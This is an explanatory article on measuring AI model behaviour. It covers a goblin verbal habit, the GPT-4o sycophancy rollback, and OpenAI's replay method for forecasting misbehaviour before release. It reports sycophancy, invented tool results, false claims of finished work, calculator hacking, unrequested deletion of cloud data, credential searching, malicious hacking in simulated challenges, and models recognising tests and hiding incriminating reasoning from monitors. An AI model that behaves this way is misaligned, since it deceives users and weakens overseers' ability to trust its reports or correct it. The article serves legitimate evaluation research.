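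In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how well the instruction worked. After the instruction became public, outsiders ran small tests. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sent several prompts ten times each to five GPT models, with no system prompt and with the Codex one. When asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times with no system prompt. Neither chose it with the Codex prompt. But when asked for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4 chose a goblin three times with the Codex prompt and never with no system prompt, a difference that could be chance.

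GPT-5.5, the model the instruction was written for, never said "goblin" in these tests, even without the instruction, so the tests can't show an improvement. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, it answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. The test didn't remove the goblin line on its own, so the rest of the long Codex prompt may have caused the change. OpenAI has published a command that removes the line, so anyone could run that comparison. Ordinary coding tasks would be worth including, because a similarly harmless-looking line in Claude Code's prompt lowered the quality of its code.

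The post took the scarcity of goblins as evidence that training on ratings had not caused the habit. OpenAI's account contradicts that conclusion. Most of the test prompts asked for a single word, but the habit appeared in metaphors, which need longer prose. Ten runs would also usually miss a habit that appears in only 1% of answers. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had much more text to count. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena plotted creature words across GPT models from its own traffic, with no instruction to suppress them, and that the plot supported the users' complaints.

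PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid solution". That is fair for GPT-5.5, but the changes to the reward and the training data address the cause, and their effect should appear in later models. There is little public evidence on this. Wu and colleagues reviewed the models available on 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases. Zhao and colleagues tested another way to contain such habits. During training, they penalised a model when its answers without a system prompt moved away from those it gave before the training. In Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, without reducing them under the training prompt.

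### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Goblins were easy to count once someone thought of searching for the word. A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a more serious change in tone, even though it had run a randomised comparison before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

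OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update generally did well on the company's own test sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares a small group given the new version with the remaining users. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree without good reason. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

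Random assignment can show that a new model caused users to approve more, but not that the approval was deserved. This update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that learned to flatter users could therefore score well in both training and the tests. OpenAI thought the new reward had probably increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited it, though other changes in the update may have contributed.

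Later research suggests that user approval is a poor guide here even when nobody trains a model on it. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and others, published in *Science*, with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they rated the validating assistants higher and trusted them more. An operator who counted only thumbs-up ratings would have recorded the harmful answers as an improvement.

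OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The discovery of the goblins fits the second promise, since the first check included them only because one researcher had noticed a few and asked for them to be included.

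## Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI learned about the goblins and the GPT-4o flattery when people were already using the models. To find faults earlier, it now takes users' conversations with one model and replays them on the next model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation and published a detailed test of it in June 2026.

About half of the replay forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates came within a factor of 1.5 of the rates later measured in ChatGPT, but assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gave about the same typical error. Replay was more useful for predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become much more or less common.

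### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

1. The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model answers each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
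4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each, and counts. If 25 of 100,000 replayed answers contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same graders count the same things in the new model's real traffic.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by business accounts, by OpenAI employees, through the API or through the coding agent Codex. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary chats much better than work with documents or code.

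They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final answer in each conversation, and for these nine it could also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

The list leaves out flattery and verbal habits, though OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that the method could measure any property of a model's answers.

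### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts turned out

The team publicly filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

The table gives seven of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 answers.

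| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
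| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for tool results is the most impressive, because it anticipated a threefold rise almost exactly.

Williams and colleagues tested whether replay can predict the direction of a change by comparing it with OpenAI's usual evaluation, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The hard prompts cover only disallowed content. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was right in all 4 cases and the hard prompts in 2.

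Replay's five-case lead is weak evidence that it works better than the hard prompts. Three of the five cases concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction of change, which counted as a miss. That is a real weakness of a fixed test set, but these cases are little evidence of how the two methods compare when both give an answer. Without extremism, replay leads by 9 of 10 to 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were slightly ahead, with 9 right against 8.

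### Replay against the assumption of no change

Assuming that each rate will stay the same is free, so a forecast that costs hundreds of thousands of replayed answers ought to beat it. Before seeing the outcomes, the team chose a score for this comparison. If r is the share of answers that turned out to have a fault and p is the forecast share, the score is

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. If someone reversed the sign of each category's difference at random, the average would look at least as good for replay 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that replay beat the assumption of no change.

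This result depends heavily on a few common faults. Replay's proportional error was by far the largest for calculator hacking, where it scored worse than the assumption of no change by 0.00057. For statements that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue, replay was off by a factor of only 2.5 but scored worse by 0.00100, because these statements are about nine times as common as calculator hacking. Without the untrue statements, replay would have had the better average score.

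Correcting an error in that category also changed the result. The registered figures gave GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The correction raised p from 0.20 to the final 0.66.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that replay had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of that contrast arises because they sorted the categories by how much the rates actually changed, so the assumption of no change had to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer forecasting before a release doesn't know which group a category will fall into.

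Replay also gave better estimates than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The team used a crude method to turn test results into rates, fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so its estimated rate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The p-value for the comparison between replay and the hard prompts is 0.047, but the team doesn't treat the result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

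The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates across three releases. Much of that correlation arises because some faults are always common and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates alone have a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual rates.

### The worst forecast

Calculator hacking is a fault in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the four releases. Their audit later found the fault in replays of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single, fairly common fault.

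For GPT-5.4, replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, or about 12 cases in 700,000. The actual rate was 35.2, or about 246 cases. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted that the problem would shrink to less than a sixth of its size, but it more than tripled.

An error like this can have two sources. The replay environment may differ from the real service, or the old model's conversations may differ from those that people go on to have with the new one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. In terms of rates:

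forecast ÷ actual = (GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 replayed on its own) × (GPT-5.4 replayed on its own ÷ GPT-5.4 in use)

Only the conversations differ in the first ratio, with the model and environment held fixed, and only the environment differs in the second, which uses conversations from the same release. The errors can cancel, so if the first ratio were 0.5 and the second 2, the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

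Across all 20 categories, the difference in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it has since fixed. A fault that depends on a browser tool would be especially sensitive to such differences.

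This is better news for the method than the reverse would have been, because engineers can improve an environment but can't know in advance what users will ask. It also affects how to read later results, such as OpenAI's report in the GPT-5.6 system card that it saw no calculator hacking in replays of the new model. After the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result is reassuring only if the new environment can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

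### Comparing one replay with another

An unreleased model has no conversations of its own to replay, but the current model does. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations while preparing GPT-5.6. The replayed rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, and in several categories the gap was too large to be chance.

If the environment distorts both models' answers in the same way, comparing the two replays removes the distortion. OpenAI used this comparison to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing several categories, so one such result could be due to chance.

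In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi compared replays in the same way for the previous release and judged the changes about even overall. Overconfident answers and claims to be human had increased, while invented tool results had decreased.

Multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two replays would turn such a comparison into a forecast. The published GPT-5.4 figures allow a rough test. For harassment, the adjustment raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, further from the actual 11.4. Over the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures, the adjustment makes the forecast worse about as often as it improves it, so the environment evidently doesn't affect every model equally.

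### Changes within a single release

Replay relies on recent conversations resembling those the new model will have. To see how stable traffic is, Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, but the reverse was true for the largest changes.

Anyone who simply compares behaviour before and after a release can therefore mistake a change that was happening anyway for an effect of the new model. The team also concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts than the long periods it had sampled for broad coverage.

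It isn't clear how much of the weekly variation came from users. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these releases, and the four days of word limits in Claude Code show that one line in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour. Some of the variation could also be chance. GPT-5.2's sample of 200,000 conversations covers just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a fault with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its measured rate could double or fall to zero by chance.

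An operator could separate these explanations by replaying a large sample of conversations from each week with one model and one system prompt. Any variation between weeks beyond chance would then come from what users asked or from the earlier answers in their conversations.

### Whether a model can recognise a test

Replays may also show more accurately than ordinary evaluations how a model behaves, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI says that such recognition has already affected the results of evaluations of misaligned behaviour.

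Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They took its answers from real traffic, replays and ordinary evaluations, then had separate copies of the model read each full exchange and judge whether it was a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

| Source of the text | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or monitoring |
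|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to earn rewards | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The lowest detection rate among the ordinary evaluations was 98.9%, on a private question-answering set. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It misclassified 5% of real conversations as tests, often when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

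A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. The maths questions were almost always recognisable as tests, but the model seldom reasoned about being graded while answering them. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because the model mentioned being tested in over a quarter of them, and the monitors judged that this often affected its decisions. A good score on such a test might mean that the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

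Replays closely match real traffic partly because everything in a replay before the last answer is real. But GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning about 54 times in 299,000 real conversations and about 21 times in 300,000 replays, a difference too large to be chance. A commenter on the forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues suggested that models grow suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, replays without realistic tools would contain fewer such surprises, and a lower rate of suspicion would be a sign that a replay has too few of them.

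### Simulated tools for coding agents

Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and contact other services. Those files and services often can't be recreated as they were during the original conversation. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another LLM play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

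- the original conversation, so that an identical call gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 then saw two endings to the same task, one real and one replayed, and had to pick the real one. It picked the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds, partly to improve this score, so the result may not carry over to other judges. In the system cards for the next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the replay 42% and 42.6% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing.

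Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that it took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in replayed coding tasks. These are actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's actual use inside the company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite change for the next model. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% fall that is very unlikely to be chance. But Astra searched for credentials more often.

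Test awareness is one reason to be cautious about that fall. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the near-perfect match found in ChatGPT replays didn't hold here. After removing every task in which either model showed such signs, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though suspicion that went unstated might contribute.

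The company considers the 42.6% figure more informative about test awareness, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. But that figure measures Sol's ability to pick out a replay shown beside the real ending, not Astra's reasoning while it works.

The monitor also relies on reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect less evidence in the reasoning rather than less misbehaviour. Having people check a sample of the actions without the reasoning would help to show how much.

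### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

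That is better than one might expect, given that the conversations are old and 3% of those sampled consist only of a greeting. The forecasts are still rough, though. In an analysis of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measured 10 cases per 100,000 could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

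Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonest and evasive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. That makes sense, because an answer that hides a doubt looks just like a confident one.

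WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work (longer, multi-step tasks with tools). These include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming to have finished a task. They report "raw multiplicative errors" about 37 times larger for these categories than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight categories in that average are the agentic ones. The 37 may refer to absolute differences in rates, which are larger for common faults.

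The likelihood-based score was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, but it too penalises the same proportional error more heavily when a fault is common, as several of these are. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but a failure is plausible because WildChat contains little of the tool use that these faults depend on. Calculator hacking is an exception. GPT-5.1 did it about as often in WildChat replays as in real use, presumably because it had a browser tool in the replays, even though the original conversations were plain chats.

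Public conversation sets have an advantage over private logs because anyone can run competing companies' models on them. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any answer it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

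This close agreement is odd because one method uses everyday chats and the other tests for deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely reflect ordinary quality, such as how well a model follows instructions or handles uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader barely changed the models' ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

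### What replay can miss

A clean result rules out only faults common enough to appear in the sample, which follows from the earlier calculation for rare behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure could be far rarer.

Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help find rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations overall, but only in the 1% that concern drug doses. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. A sample of 100,000 conversations about doses would contain about ten, and multiplying the fault rate in that sample by 1% would give the overall rate. But the developer has to know which kinds of conversation are risky, and some dangerous situations may hardly occur in past traffic.

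The AI Security Institute, for example, put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as attacking open-source projects that had nothing to do with its task. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these runs don't show how often it would do this for real. But replaying employees' ordinary coding tasks would be unlikely to reveal the behaviour, because those tasks would seldom create such an opportunity.

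Replay also can't show how people will respond to a new model. Users wrote the recorded messages to its predecessor, knowing what that model could do. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, and the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only modest errors. But a model with a major new ability could attract quite different requests. For example, someone who has only ever asked for a draft email may start asking the assistant to send it.

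Checking a forecast after release doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader labels both the replayed answers and the real ones. Suppose a fault has a true rate of 20 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 300. Replay might forecast 320 and the grader might count 320 in real traffic, so the forecast would look perfect. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is known to produce more false alarms than others, and that category had the most weight in the GPT-5.4 score.

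Software changes can easily prevent a developer from checking its estimates after release. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI again replayed conversations with the previous model and published its estimates. By the time of the GPT-5.6 system card, it had changed its software so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. It could make them possible by keeping a working copy of the old software and graders until it has the new model's first weeks of traffic.
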